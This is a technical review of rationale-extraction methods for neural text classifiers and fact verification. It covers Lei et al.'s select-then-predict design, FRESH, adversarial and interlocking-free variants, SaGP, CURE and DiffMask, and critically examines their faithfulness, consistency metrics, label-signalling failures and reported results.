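Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their main task was to predict a beer reviewer's ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. The explainer gives each word of the review a probability of selection, and training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a mask at random, using these probabilities.
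2. Give the predictor only the selected words and have it predict the rating.
3. Calculate the cost of the mask.
4. Adjust the predictor to reduce its error, and adjust the explainer to make costly masks less likely.

The cost has three terms:

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × selected words + λ₂ × switches

A switch is a point where a selected word meets an unselected one. Five consecutive words in the middle of a review have two switches, while five isolated words have ten, so the last term favours whole phrases. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity count relative to accuracy. The explainer is trained without labels showing which words matter. Reviews average 145 words, which allows about 2¹⁴⁵ masks, so training can only sample a few.

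For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators labelled as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that used attention weights. This is a good result for plausibility, but it doesn't show how the model reached its ratings.

### Training three parts separately

Sampling masks makes training unstable. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the joint design with BERT and trained it with five random seeds. On a set of sentences from film reviews, its macro-F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. Their own system, FRESH, trains its parts one after another:

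1. A support model learns to predict the label from the full text. Its attention weights or gradients provide a score for every word.
2. The explainer turns the scores into a rationale of fixed length. It takes either the top-scoring words or the continuous stretch with the highest total. This step can be a simple rule or another trained model.
3. The predictor, a new classifier, learns to predict the label from the rationales alone.

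The scores don't have to explain the support model faithfully, because FRESH never outputs that model's predictions. With attention scores, results on the film-review sentences ranged only from 0.80 to 0.82.

On MultiRC, the best of four versions of FRESH reached a macro-F1 of 0.67 from 20% of the passage, against 0.68 for a classifier that read all of it. The other three versions scored between 0.63 and 0.66. The joint design reached 0.62 or 0.64, depending on whether it selected continuous text. All of them also received the complete question and answer.

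The best version used about 60 consecutive words, which is surprising for a dataset whose questions require several sentences. The needed sentences may often be neighbours, or the full-text classifier may not have combined them well, since 0.68 is a low score with two labels. On the film-review sentences, where the full-text classifier was much better, using only 20% of the text lowered macro-F1 from 0.90 to 0.81. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) describe such a loss as typical of select-then-predict models, because the predictor can't use the hidden text.

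### What the guarantee covers

The complete model can be written in one line:

label = predictor(the words of x that explainer(x) selects)

The input x appears twice, once to provide the words that the predictor reads and once to determine which words those are. The guarantee covers only the first role. If E5 is outside the rationale for the Panax claim, the predictor never reads it, but rewording E5 could still lead the explainer to select different words from E1 and E4, which could change the verdict.

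Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can show which text the predictor used, but not why the explainer selected it or what the predictor did with it. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still describes the design as guaranteeing that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. A user could check a verdict by rewording an unselected sentence and rerunning the explainer and predictor. If the verdict changes, it depended on text outside the rationale.

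### A full stop for "supports", a comma for "refutes"

The main objection is that an explainer can encode the label in the text it selects. Suppose an explainer processes the Panax claim and all five evidence sentences, predicts the label "supports", and selects only a full stop. For refuted claims, it selects a comma. The predictor learns which label each mark stands for and could reach perfect accuracy from punctuation alone.

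By the usual standard, the full stop is a faithful rationale because the predictor received no other text. It also incurs only a small penalty under Lei and colleagues' formula. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) restates the usual training objective as maximising the mutual information between the rationale and the label, meaning how much the rationale reduces uncertainty about the label. A full stop that always stands for "supports" reduces that uncertainty as much as the best evidence could.

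*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) calls this failure degeneration. In its toy example, the explainer selects the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. In a real example, a negative beer review includes the words "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", but one of the paper's models selected only ". looks", "no" and "no". This model was especially prone to the problem because its explainer first predicted the label from the full text and then used that prediction when selecting words.

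Jacovi and Goldberg call rationales that carry information in such unexpected ways Trojan explanations. To look for them, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, the classifier scored 69.1% for Lei and colleagues' design and 54.2% for FRESH. On news articles with four topics, where guessing would score 25%, it scored 41.4% for Lei and colleagues' design and 35.4% for FRESH.

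These results show that the masks contain information about the label, but not that the predictors used it. Even a rationale that selects real evidence can reveal something about the label through its position, for example if critics tend to put praise at the end of a review. The FRESH results do show that training the explainer and predictor separately is not a complete solution. Separate training stops the explainer from adapting to the predictor, but the explainer's scores still come from a model trained to predict the labels from the full text. The predictor can learn any pattern those scores leave in the rationales.

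*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) also argues that these models are less interpretable than they seem and calls for stricter evaluation. Holvoet ran a strict test on FEVER in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (2025). A claim can't be checked without knowing what it is, so Holvoet penalized select-then-predict models during training for selecting any words from the claim. The explainer could still read the claim, but the predictor received only words from the evidence.

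| What the predictor received | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full claim and evidence | 0.92 |
| Full evidence without the claim | 0.56 |
| A selection of 10% of the text, with nothing from the claim | 0.80 |
| A selection of 20% of the text, with nothing from the claim | 0.78 |

A small selection from the evidence was therefore far more useful than all the evidence, which is only possible if the choice of words itself carried information. One rationale for a "supports" verdict consisted almost entirely of "papua", "indonesia" and "guinea", repeated in various orders. Holvoet couldn't work out how this encoded the verdict. The code may be less arbitrary than one based on punctuation, because an explainer that picks evidence words matching the claim would reveal roughly what the claim was to the predictor. Even so, the verdict would depend on the claim, which the rationale leaves out.

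The penalty pushed the models towards this behaviour, but some did so without it. Ordinary models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, depending on the random seed, and some of those that selected only 2% to 4% still reached a test accuracy of 0.75 to 0.77. This is the strongest evidence that signalling happens in practice, but the same test wouldn't work on most fact-checking classifiers because they always receive the whole claim.

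Holvoet also measures signalling by giving the rationales to an independent predictor trained on full texts and comparing its accuracy with the original predictor's. For the models that avoided the claim, the independent predictor scored 0.49 on validation data and the original scored 0.82, a gap of 0.33. Some of this gap may arise because the independent predictor is unfamiliar with fragments. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) propose a fairer test that uses a separate predictor trained to handle any subset of the input.

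An explainer can also signal its decision through a rationale that looks reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The explainer has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and classifies the review as negative for that reason, but it passes on only "disappointed". The predictor also outputs "negative", and the user sees an understandable mistake instead of a prejudice. In the Panax case, an explainer could base its decision on the islands and then select E1 and E4. That rationale would look perfect to an annotator, so this kind of signalling is harder to notice than signalling with a full stop.

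### An adversary that reads the unselected text

If a rationale only encodes the label, the real evidence must still be in the text that the explainer left out. Yu and colleagues therefore discourage such encoding by adding an adversary, a second predictor trained to predict the label from the unselected text. The explainer is trained to select text that makes the first predictor more accurate and the adversary less accurate.

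Let Lₚ be the predictor's loss, a measure of its error, and Lᵤ the adversary's loss on the unselected text. The explainer minimises

Lₚ + λ₁ × gap penalty + λ₂ × length penalty + λ₃ × switching penalty

gap penalty = max(Lₚ − Lᵤ + h, 0)

The adversary separately minimises its own loss, Lᵤ. The gap penalty is zero when Lᵤ exceeds the predictor's loss, Lₚ, by at least the margin h. Suppose h is 0.5 and the rationale is just a full stop, from which the predictor gets the label perfectly, so Lₚ is 0. The adversary has all the evidence and might have a loss of 0.1, which gives a penalty of 0.4. If the explainer selects the evidence instead and the adversary can only give two labels equal probability, Lᵤ rises to 0.69 and the penalty is 0.

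Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance. The table shows how accurately a predictor could recover the label from the rationale and from the unselected text. For the versions without an adversary, they trained an extra predictor on the unselected text afterwards.

| Explainer | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the unselected text |
|---|---|---|
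| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same with an adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Explainer that predicts the label first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same with an adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The adversary made the biggest difference for the explainer that predicts the label first. Without it, this explainer had the most accurate predictor in the table but left almost all the useful information outside the rationale, so ranking the models by accuracy alone would have put the one with the worst explanations first. With the adversary, accuracy from the unselected text fell by 12 points but stayed far above the 50% expected from guessing.

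The paper proves that a rationale with all the desired properties is an optimal solution to this objective, but not that training will find it. The adversary also doesn't test what the predictor relies on. If an explainer selects the useful evidence along with a comma that signals the label, the remaining text may be uninformative even though the predictor uses only the comma.

Multi-hop datasets raise two more difficulties. When a PolitiHop article contains several sufficient sets of sentences, the adversary can succeed until the explainer has selected something from every set, and that selection may exceed the length limit. The wording of a HoVer claim can also reveal its label, so an adversary that reads the claim would do better than chance whatever the explainer selected.

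This informational separation is much more demanding than Si and colleagues' consistency, which only counts words. If an explainer selects E3 and marks only its full stop, consistency is a perfect 1 because no marked word lies outside the selected sentence, yet an adversary would find nearly all the evidence in the unselected text. Conversely, stray word marks in E5 lower the consistency score but leave the combined rationale unchanged, so an adversary would read the same text with or without them.

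The adversary measures how well the unselected text predicts the correct label, not whether a particular verdict depended on that text. It can therefore push an explainer to include E2 and E5 because they help predict the correct label, even if the classifier's verdict did not depend on them.

### When both parts get stuck

Joint training can also fail without any signalling. Yu and colleagues (2021) describe one such failure, which they call interlocking, in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The predictor learns only from the text the explainer selects, so it doesn't learn to use any other text well. Training then doesn't push the explainer to select better text.

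In their example, one of two sentences is more informative. The table shows the loss for each combination, where lower is better.

| | Predictor used to the better sentence | Predictor used to the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer selects the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Explainer selects the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

If the explainer and predictor have both settled on the worse sentence, the loss is 2. It rises to 10 if only the explainer switches and to 20 if only the predictor does, so neither can reduce the loss by changing alone. The paper attributes this to the training loss being a concave function of the selection probabilities, even if the predictor adapts as well as it can to each selection policy. An explainer that chose each sentence half the time would have a loss of at least 1.5, the average of the losses for the better sentence (1) and the worse one (2), and possibly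 more than 2. Training that moves in small steps may therefore never get from the worse sentence to the better one.

To provoke interlocking, the researchers first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which usually describes appearance. They then trained the whole model to predict the palate rating. After 20 rounds of the initial training, the explainer selected the opening sentence for every test review, although it was the right choice for only 0.2% of them. The model still predicted 75.6% of the labels correctly, because a beer's different ratings tend to be correlated.

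Interlocking doesn't make a rationale unfaithful. If the predictor used the opening sentence, the rationale correctly exposes a poor model. Interlocking may be worse for multi-hop claims, however. If an explainer selects E1 but not E4, the predictor never learns to combine them, so adding E4 may bring no immediate benefit.

The paper's solution, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, weighted by attention. The explainer learns from this predictor, and another loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, only the predictor that reads the selected text remains. When the target was aroma, A2R reduced the share of reviews in which the explainer selected the opening sentence from 80.5% to 41.5%. It failed when the target was palate, where the share was still 97%.

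FRESH is less exposed to interlocking because its support model reads the full text before any of it is removed. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that earlier remedies only reduce the problem in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*. They train the two parts separately and use a genetic algorithm, which searches many candidate solutions at once instead of improving one in small steps. *Learn from A Rationalist* describes a similar "chicken and egg" dilemma and has small models learn from the rationales and predictions of a larger one.

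### Patterns that joint training creates

A punctuation code needs an initial link between punctuation and the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how joint training can create this link in a dataset that lacks it.

Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and every review contains a full stop. Knowing that a review contains one reveals nothing about its label. But if the explainer happens to select the full stop in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, a selected full stop means that the review is positive with a probability of 0.8:

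P(positive | review contains ".") = 0.5

P(positive | explainer selected ".") = 0.8

The predictor learns to treat the full stop as a positive sign. This rewards the explainer for selecting it in positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern. Cleaning the dataset can't prevent this, because the pattern comes from the explainer's selections.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues had an explainer select a random 10% of each beer review and trained a predictor on these fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% of the same fragments right, so they contained little evidence. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised the fragments. The experiment shows that a predictor can easily fit meaningless selections, but not that an explainer and a predictor developed a code that works on new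 text.

Their remedy also uses an adversary, but this one attacks the predictor by selecting text from a review to make it give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker only has to select one from a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two labels when given the attacker's selection.

In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the method's selections matched the human-marked words better than the standard design's did. On hotel reviews about service, the F1 score for this match rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so accuracy was again a poor measure of the quality of rationales. Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

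They didn't test the attack on fact verification, but it might suit that task. If a false claim has one true part, the attacker could select the evidence for that part. The predictor would then learn that this evidence alone is not enough for "supports", as a multi-hop classifier should.

### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that a classifier first predicts a label from the full text. An explainer then selects part of the text, and the classifier has to give the same label when it receives only that part. The explainer can't use a code to influence the original label, because the classifier has already predicted it. Hiding text also doesn't reduce the accuracy of that prediction.

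This design guarantees less than select-then-predict models do. It shows that the selected text is enough to produce the label, but not that the classifier relied on nothing else. The check is also a deletion test, so Jacovi and Goldberg train the classifier partly on randomly shortened texts.

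## What happens when an explainer is trained for both criteria?

Letting the classifier predict first keeps the explainer from influencing the verdict. Si and colleagues go further by fully training and freezing the classifier before they train an explainer for it. They built two systems this way. They trained SaGP (2022) for faithfulness alone, and it selects whole pieces of evidence. They trained CURE (2023, revised in 2024) for consistency as well, and it also selects words.

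### SaGP: choosing part of a graph

SaGP explains a classifier for FEVEROUS, where each claim comes with 20 sentences or table cells. The classifier joins each sentence or cell to the claim to form a node in a graph, and links every node to every other. A graph network then updates each node with information from the nodes linked to it, and the classifier uses the updated nodes to predict the verdict.

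The explainer leaves the network's weights alone and adds a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. A node mask weakens a node's own content. An edge mask weakens the links, with a separate number for each direction, because A may help to interpret B without B helping to interpret A. With an edge mask σ(P), the update becomes

updated nodes = relu((L ⊙ σ(P)) H W)

H holds the current nodes, W holds the frozen weights, and L holds the strength of each link. The symbol ⊙ multiplies entries one by one, so an entry near 0 in σ(P) cuts a link. Relu turns negative values into zeros. A small extra layer then gives each node a probability of belonging to the rationale. SaGP adds up the nodes, weighted by these probabilities, and predicts the verdict from the sum.

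It fits the masks separately for each claim, over 100 rounds of training, using three main losses:

- The fidelity loss is the cross-entropy between the verdict from the weighted nodes and the verdict from the unmasked graph. It grows as the two verdicts diverge.
- The compactness loss is meant to divide the nodes clearly into selected and unselected ones.
- The topology loss grows when the original links are hard to reconstruct from the updated nodes.

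Two smaller penalties limit the size of the masks and push their entries towards 0 or 1.

This design doesn't quite meet the definition of faithfulness. A node with a probability of 0.4 would normally count as unselected, but it still contributes to the verdict at 40% strength. A selected node can also contain information from an unselected one if the link between them is kept. The losses also don't measure what happens when the rationale is missing.

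These are the main results on FEVEROUS, in per cent. Information bottleneck is an earlier method that picks sentences by how much they reveal about the label.

| Method | Verdict accuracy | Match with annotated evidence (F1) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 77.30 | 65.28 | 20.08 |
| SaGP, edge mask | 85.15 | 80.08 | 45.33 |
| The same without the topology loss | 85.15 | 80.01 | 45.30 |
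| The same without the compactness loss | 85.15 | 80.25 | 46.22 |
| SaGP, node mask | 82.26 | 70.47 | 38.56 |
| SaGP, both masks | 82.08 | 70.40 | 38.66 |
| SaGP, both masks, trained on human labels | 82.15 | 85.80 | 61.94 |

The edge mask barely reduces accuracy from the 85.6% that the classifier reaches on the full input. The last two columns measure plausibility and reveal little about the classifier, as the bottom two rows show. Human labels raised the exact match by 23 points without changing verdict accuracy. The classifier apparently reaches its verdicts about equally well from quite different selections, so accuracy doesn't indicate which selection it relied on.

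### Why the compactness loss does so little

Removing the compactness loss slightly improved the match with annotated evidence. Its formula suggests why:

compactness loss = ‖norm(SᵀAS) − I‖

S holds each node's probabilities of being selected and unselected, and A records which nodes are linked. SᵀAS is a two-by-two table of the links within the selected group, within the unselected group, and between the groups. I is the table with no links between the groups.

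This target suits a graph with natural clusters, but here every node has a link to every other, so any division leaves many links between the groups. If norm scales each row of the table to sum to 1, which Si and colleagues don't specify, the loss for 20 nodes is 1.18 when SaGP selects exactly five, 1.05 when it selects exactly ten, and lowest, at 1, when every node has a probability of 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore pushes SaGP towards uncertainty about every node rather than a clear selection of five. In the ablations, the loss mainly improved stability. With both masks, removing it raised the F1 from 70.40 to 73.64, but also raised the standard deviation over three runs from 0.21 to 4.80.

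The topology loss has a similar flaw. The original graph has the same links for every claim, so reconstructing it involves nothing specific to the claim.

### Links that don't add up

Si and colleagues write that the edge mask removes about 367.4 of 420 links and keeps 3.31% of them. These figures conflict, because removing 367.4 of 420 would leave 12.5%. The total is probably wrong. Twenty nodes have 20 × 19 = 380 one-way links, and removing 367.4 of those leaves 12.6, or 3.3%. (There would be 420 links among 21 nodes.)

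The same table defines fidelity as the share of claims whose prediction stays the same after the cuts, yet it treats lower values as better and gives a value of 1.95. This is presumably the percentage of predictions that changed. Without the compactness and topology losses, SaGP kept about 18.6 links and the value fell to 1.42, so the two losses made the graph sparser but slightly reduced fidelity.

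With 12.6 links among 20 nodes, many nodes receive no information from any other. Si and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on a few important links. But it may hardly need links, because it can still add up the separate nodes at the end. That would be a problem for a method designed to capture how pieces of evidence interact. Cutting the same number of links at random would help show which interpretation is right.

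One of SaGP's failures raises the same doubt. For a claim about Victoria Falls, it selected three sentences describing the falls but missed the table cells that connect the falls to the Zambezi River, which the claim also mentions. Si and colleagues count this as an error, but SaGP was right to leave the connection out if the classifier never used it.

### Masks that training can adjust

Fitting a new mask to each claim also risks what De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, call hindsight bias. A model may have used some of the text even if dropping it doesn't change the output. Their example is a small model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the shortest sufficient rationale keeps a single 8, which is enough to produce the same answer. But the model is right on over 99% of test sequences,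 so it must count both digits.

Their alternative, DiffMask, trains one small network on the whole dataset to predict from the model's internal activations for each word whether that word can be removed. The network should therefore learn to drop a word only when the activations already indicate that it is dispensable. In the counting task, DiffMask kept all the 8s and 1s and dropped the other digits. When De Cao and colleagues instead fitted masks to single inputs, the results resembled those of the search.

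DiffMask uses random masks to make the yes-or-no choice of words trainable. The network shifts the odds of a random number s between 0 and 1, which becomes a mask value z by stretching and clipping, for example:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

If s is 0.05, the stretched value is −0.04 and z is 0. If s is 0.95, the stretched value is 1.04 and z is 1. If s is 0.5, z is also 0.5. The mask is often exactly 0 or 1, so words are fully removed during training, but z changes smoothly between those values, which provides the gradients needed to adjust the mask.

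DiffMask replaces dropped words with a learned neutral value b, because using zeros would assume that zeros carry no information to the model. It feeds the model z · x + (1 − z) · b in place of each word x, where z = 1 keeps the word and z = 0 replaces it. It keeps as few words as possible while keeping the output within a set margin of the original. On film reviews, it masked 46.3% of the input words, and the classifier's F1 went from 37.9% to 38.3%.

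Like Jacovi and Goldberg, De Cao and colleagues reject agreement with human labels as evidence of faithfulness. CURE uses De Cao and colleagues' trainable masks, but it multiplies dropped words by zero, gives the change in output a fixed weight instead of a limit, and trains on human labels.

### How CURE works

CURE stands for "consistent multi-granular rationale extraction". Si and colleagues train it in these steps:

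1. Train a classifier based on RoBERTa, then freeze it. It reads each evidence sentence together with the claim, passes information between the sentences, and combines them into a verdict.
2. Run it on the full input and save the activations at each layer.
3. Have the word explainer read the activations for each word. It makes a decision at each layer, and a word survives only if every layer keeps it.
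4. Have the sentence explainer do the same with one set of activations per sentence.
5. Keep only the words that pass both masks. Cut the links to dropped sentences and remove those sentences from the final step that combines the evidence.
6. Run the frozen classifier again on what remains and adjust both explainers to reduce the total loss.

The classifier is frozen, so it can't learn a code from the explainers, as the second part of a select-then-predict model can. But it also hasn't learned to handle fragments, so the explainers might find some that reproduce its output for reasons unrelated to the original prediction.

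For a claim involving the James Wild Horse Trap, CURE removed one of five sentences entirely and shortened the others. It kept the phrase "built out of dead Juniper trees" in the sentence about the trap, and this phrase connects the trap to a separate article on junipers. Si and colleagues note that CURE tends to keep article titles, which often provide such connections.

### The five losses

The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms. The weights here are the ones for HoVer.

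| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | ‖f(G) − f(G′)‖₂ | 1 |
| Consistency | ½ KL(Pw ‖ M) + ½ KL(Ps ‖ M), where M = (Pw + Ps)/2 | 0.1 |
| Human sentence labels | cross-entropy(m, E) | 1 |
| Word salience | Σᵢ KL(P(zᵢ) ‖ ŝᵢ) | 0.15 |
| Length | Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ | 0.2 |

The fidelity loss is the distance between the classifier's outputs on the full input G and on the rationale G′. Si and colleagues also report this distance in their results.

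KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The consistency loss takes two distributions over the sentences, Pw from the word scores and Ps from the sentence scores, and uses KL to compare each with their average, M.

The loss for human labels compares the sentence mask m with the annotated evidence E. On HoVer, this loss has the same weight as the fidelity loss, although the two can conflict. If the classifier took the detour through the islands for the Panax claim, the fidelity loss would push the sentence explainer towards E2, E4 and E5, while the label loss would push it towards E1, E3 and E4.

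The training data has no labels for individual words, so the salience loss compares the word explainer's scores for sentence i, P(zᵢ), with scores ŝᵢ from integrated gradients. This method adds up the classifier's sensitivity to a word as the input changes from a blank to the real text. CURE therefore depends on another explanation method whose faithfulness is uncertain. Finally, the length loss adds up the scores pᵢⱼ of all words.

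### What the consistency loss rewards

The consistency loss doesn't match the definition of consistency very well. Si and colleagues get Pw by adding up the word scores in each sentence and applying a softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities. They get Ps by applying a softmax to the sentence scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Because a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs, the loss is zero when each fully selected sentence contains exactly one more marked word than each unselected one.

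Suppose the sentence explainer is certain about selecting E1, E3 and E4, every sentence has 20 words, and word scores are all 0 or 1:

| Marked words in E1, E2, E3, E4, E5 | Consistency loss (small is good) | Consistency score (large is good) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 2, 6, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8, 0, 8, 8, 0 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 8, 7, 8, 8, 7 | 0 | 0.125 |

The two perfectly consistent selections have the highest losses. In full training, the length loss discourages the extra words in the last two rows, and the consistency loss still penalises an explainer that marks far more words in unselected sentences than in selected ones. However, the consistency loss contributes little to producing a mask that leaves the unselected sentences empty. It also adds at most 0.07 to the total loss on HoVer, because its maximum is 0.69 and its weight is 0.1.

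### CURE's scores

Si and colleagues calculate CURE's consistency with the sentences it selects. They also calculate its consistency with the annotated evidence, so that they can compare CURE with methods that only mark words.

| Dataset | Consistency, CURE's sentences | Consistency, annotated sentences | Fidelity (small is good) | Accuracy, full input | Accuracy, rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
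| HoVer | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.229 | 80.0% | 77.0% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.268 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| PolitiHop | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.320 | 71.6% | 69.5% |

On HoVer, CURE marks 70% of the words in the sentences it selects and 3% in the rest. When the sentences are grouped by the human annotations instead, it marks 70% of the words in evidence sentences and 18% in the others. Most of the increase from 3% to 18% must come from sentences that CURE selected but the annotators left out. If it marks 70% of the words in those too, it selected about one in five of the sentences that the annotators left out. The same calculation for PolitiHop gives more than two in five. Some of these extra sentences may belong to alternative sets of sufficient evidence.

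The rationales are also long. On HoVer, they contain roughly half of the evidence text, while human annotators kept a fifth. More text usually makes good fidelity easier to reach but doesn't guarantee it. SHAP, a post hoc method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of other words, kept about as much of the annotated sentences on HoVer and far more of the other sentences, but its fidelity was only 2.61.

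### Taking the losses away

To find out what each loss contributes, Si and colleagues trained CURE without it. Consistency here is the version that uses annotated sentences.

| Version | HoVer consistency | HoVer fidelity | LIAR-PLUS consistency | LIAR-PLUS fidelity | PolitiHop consistency | PolitiHop fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.746 | 0.229 | 0.520 | 0.268 | 0.409 | 0.320 |
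| No consistency loss | 0.738 | 0.241 | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.374 | 0.298 |
| No human labels | 0.498 | 0.347 | 0.397 | 0.310 | 0.148 | 0.256 |
| No word salience | 0.748 | 0.233 | 0.375 | 0.254 | 0.388 | 0.337 |

The paper reports that removing the losses harmed both fidelity and consistency, with human labels mattering most and the consistency loss second. The results only partly support this, since fidelity got worse in five of the nine comparisons and better in four. Removing the consistency loss improved fidelity on LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. On LIAR-PLUS it also halved the consistency score, a larger drop than removing the human labels caused. On HoVer it made almost no difference. The table doesn't show variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be chance.

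A bigger problem is that none of these rows measures whether the two masks agree. The score uses annotated sentences in place of CURE's own, so it depends only on the word mask. The table therefore doesn't show whether removing the consistency loss lowered the agreement on HoVer from 0.95, or by how much.

Si and colleagues explain the importance of human labels by saying that without them the explainer overfits and marks words in noise sentences. The shares of marked words, which appear in the 2023 version, don't support this:

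| Dataset | Annotated sentences, with labels | Annotated sentences, without labels | Other sentences, with labels | Other sentences, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 70% | 36% | 18% | 18% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 33% | 11% | 16% | 7% |
| PolitiHop | 55% | 34% | 33% | 29% |

Without human labels, CURE marked about as many words in the unannotated sentences on HoVer as it did with labels, and fewer on LIAR-PLUS and PolitiHop. The score fell because CURE marked far fewer words in the annotated sentences. The labels seem to have taught it to keep more of what people considered relevant rather than to leave out irrelevant words.

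On PolitiHop, training the explainer without the annotators' labels lowered consistency from 0.41 to 0.15 but improved fidelity to the classifier's output from 0.320 to 0.256 (lower is better). The rationales were probably also shorter, at no more than about 30% of the text compared with roughly 40% with labels, if sentences are of similar length. One would expect these results if the classifier's reasons differed from the annotators' and training on the labels moved the explainer away from the classifier's reasons. On HoVer and LIAR-PLUS, the labels improved both scores, perhaps because the classifier's reasons were closer to the annotators' there.

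However, the PolitiHop result comes from only 141 claims and a classifier that had learned little. Of those claims, 98 have the same label, so always giving that label is right 69.5% of the time. The classifier with the full input is right 71.6% of the time, a difference of three claims.

### High scores for constant answers

CURE's accuracy on PolitiHop is 69.5%. LIME, integrated gradients and DeClarE, an attention-based fact-checking model, get the same accuracy, with a macro-F1 of 0.2734. A classifier that always predicted the most common label would get the same accuracy and macro-F1, since macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, which would be 0.820 for the most common label and zero for the other two.

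CURE predicts labels other than the most common one at least occasionally, since its macro-F1 is 0.3236 in one of Si and colleagues' tables and 0.3459 in another. But it still gets 98 claims right, so each correct prediction on a rarer label was offset by an error on the most common one. Without human labels, its macro-F1 was 0.4214 at the same accuracy. This suggests that the labels made it harder to preserve the classifier's behaviour on this dataset.

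LIME's consistency of 0.71 on HoVer is the highest apart from CURE's. LIME gets this score by marking 10% of the words in annotated sentences and 3% in the others. These rationales are apparently too short for the classifier to use, because its macro-F1 of 0.333 is again what it would get by always giving the same answer.

Fidelity scores don't reliably reveal this failure. On HoVer, LIME has a better fidelity score than DiffMask (0.84 versus 1.16), yet the classifier predicts 71.5% of verdicts correctly from DiffMask's rationales.

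FRESH has the opposite problem. It is faithful by design in the usual sense, but its consistency on HoVer is −0.74, the lowest in the table. It marked 33% of the words in annotated sentences and 56% in the others. This means that FRESH relied heavily on text that the annotators considered unnecessary. It doesn't reflect a contradiction between two masks, because FRESH doesn't select sentences. With a verdict accuracy of 60%, FRESH may be a poor classifier with an accurate explanation. HoVer is an extreme case, as its consistency was 0.29 on LIAR-PLUS and 0.15 on PolitiHop.

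### Is the fidelity comparison fair?

CURE has the best fidelity on all three datasets, but it was the only method in the comparison trained to reduce the distance that fidelity measures. Its lead shows that the training worked, but is much weaker evidence that CURE describes the classifier better than other methods do. A measure that CURE wasn't trained on, such as comprehensiveness, would be a better test.

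DiffMask has the worst fidelity on LIAR-PLUS (4.22) and PolitiHop (2.45), although it should have been a strong competitor because it also trains for a similar output. Si and colleagues say that DiffMask's only constraint is the penalty on length, but the method De Cao and colleagues describe also limits the change in output. If Si and colleagues ran DiffMask without this limit, they compared CURE with a weakened version of it.

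SHAP's fidelity of 2.61 on HoVer is also puzzlingly large. The classifier's last step gives each label a value between 0 and 1, so with two labels, two sets of values can be at most 1.41 apart. Either fidelity uses some other output, or the baselines explained a different classifier, in which case their scores aren't comparable with CURE's.

### Later work

Newer papers cite CURE but don't settle these questions. *Fact in Fragments* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-3.5 to split a claim into simple facts and check them one at a time. Its verdict accuracy is higher than CURE's on all three datasets, most clearly on PolitiHop, with 74.1% against 69.5%. The paper's figures for CURE are identical to the published ones, so this isn't a replication. It also describes LIAR-PLUS as having six labels and 10,240 training claims, while CURE's results come from a version with three labels and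 6,341 training claims.

Bussotti and Papotti (2025), in *Refining Attention for Explainable and Noise-Robust Fact-Checking with Transformers*, list work by Si and colleagues among the systems that train an explainer in parallel with the verdict. They object that the evidence such systems highlight often differs from what the classifier uses, though they don't test this on CURE. In their own system, ATTUN, a small added layer reads the classifier's attention weights and labels each piece of evidence as useful or noise. The classifier and this layer train together:

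total loss = verdict loss + γ × evidence loss

On FEVEROUS with RoBERTa, ATTUN found useful evidence with an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.36 when the classifier was trained first and the explainer separately. Verdict accuracy rose from 60% to 68%. Joint training helps a model find what annotators marked, but that is a gain in plausibility. Like CURE, ATTUN needs human labels. *S-Explainer*, from 2026, combines select-then-predict rationales with multi-hop question answering.

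Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, avoid training an explainer at all. They argue that an explainer built separately from the classifier can't guarantee that the classifier relies on the evidence it selects. They keep the claim fixed, run the classifier on many subsets of the evidence, and use LIME or SHAP to give each whole piece a contribution:

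prediction ≈ sum of the contributions + intercept

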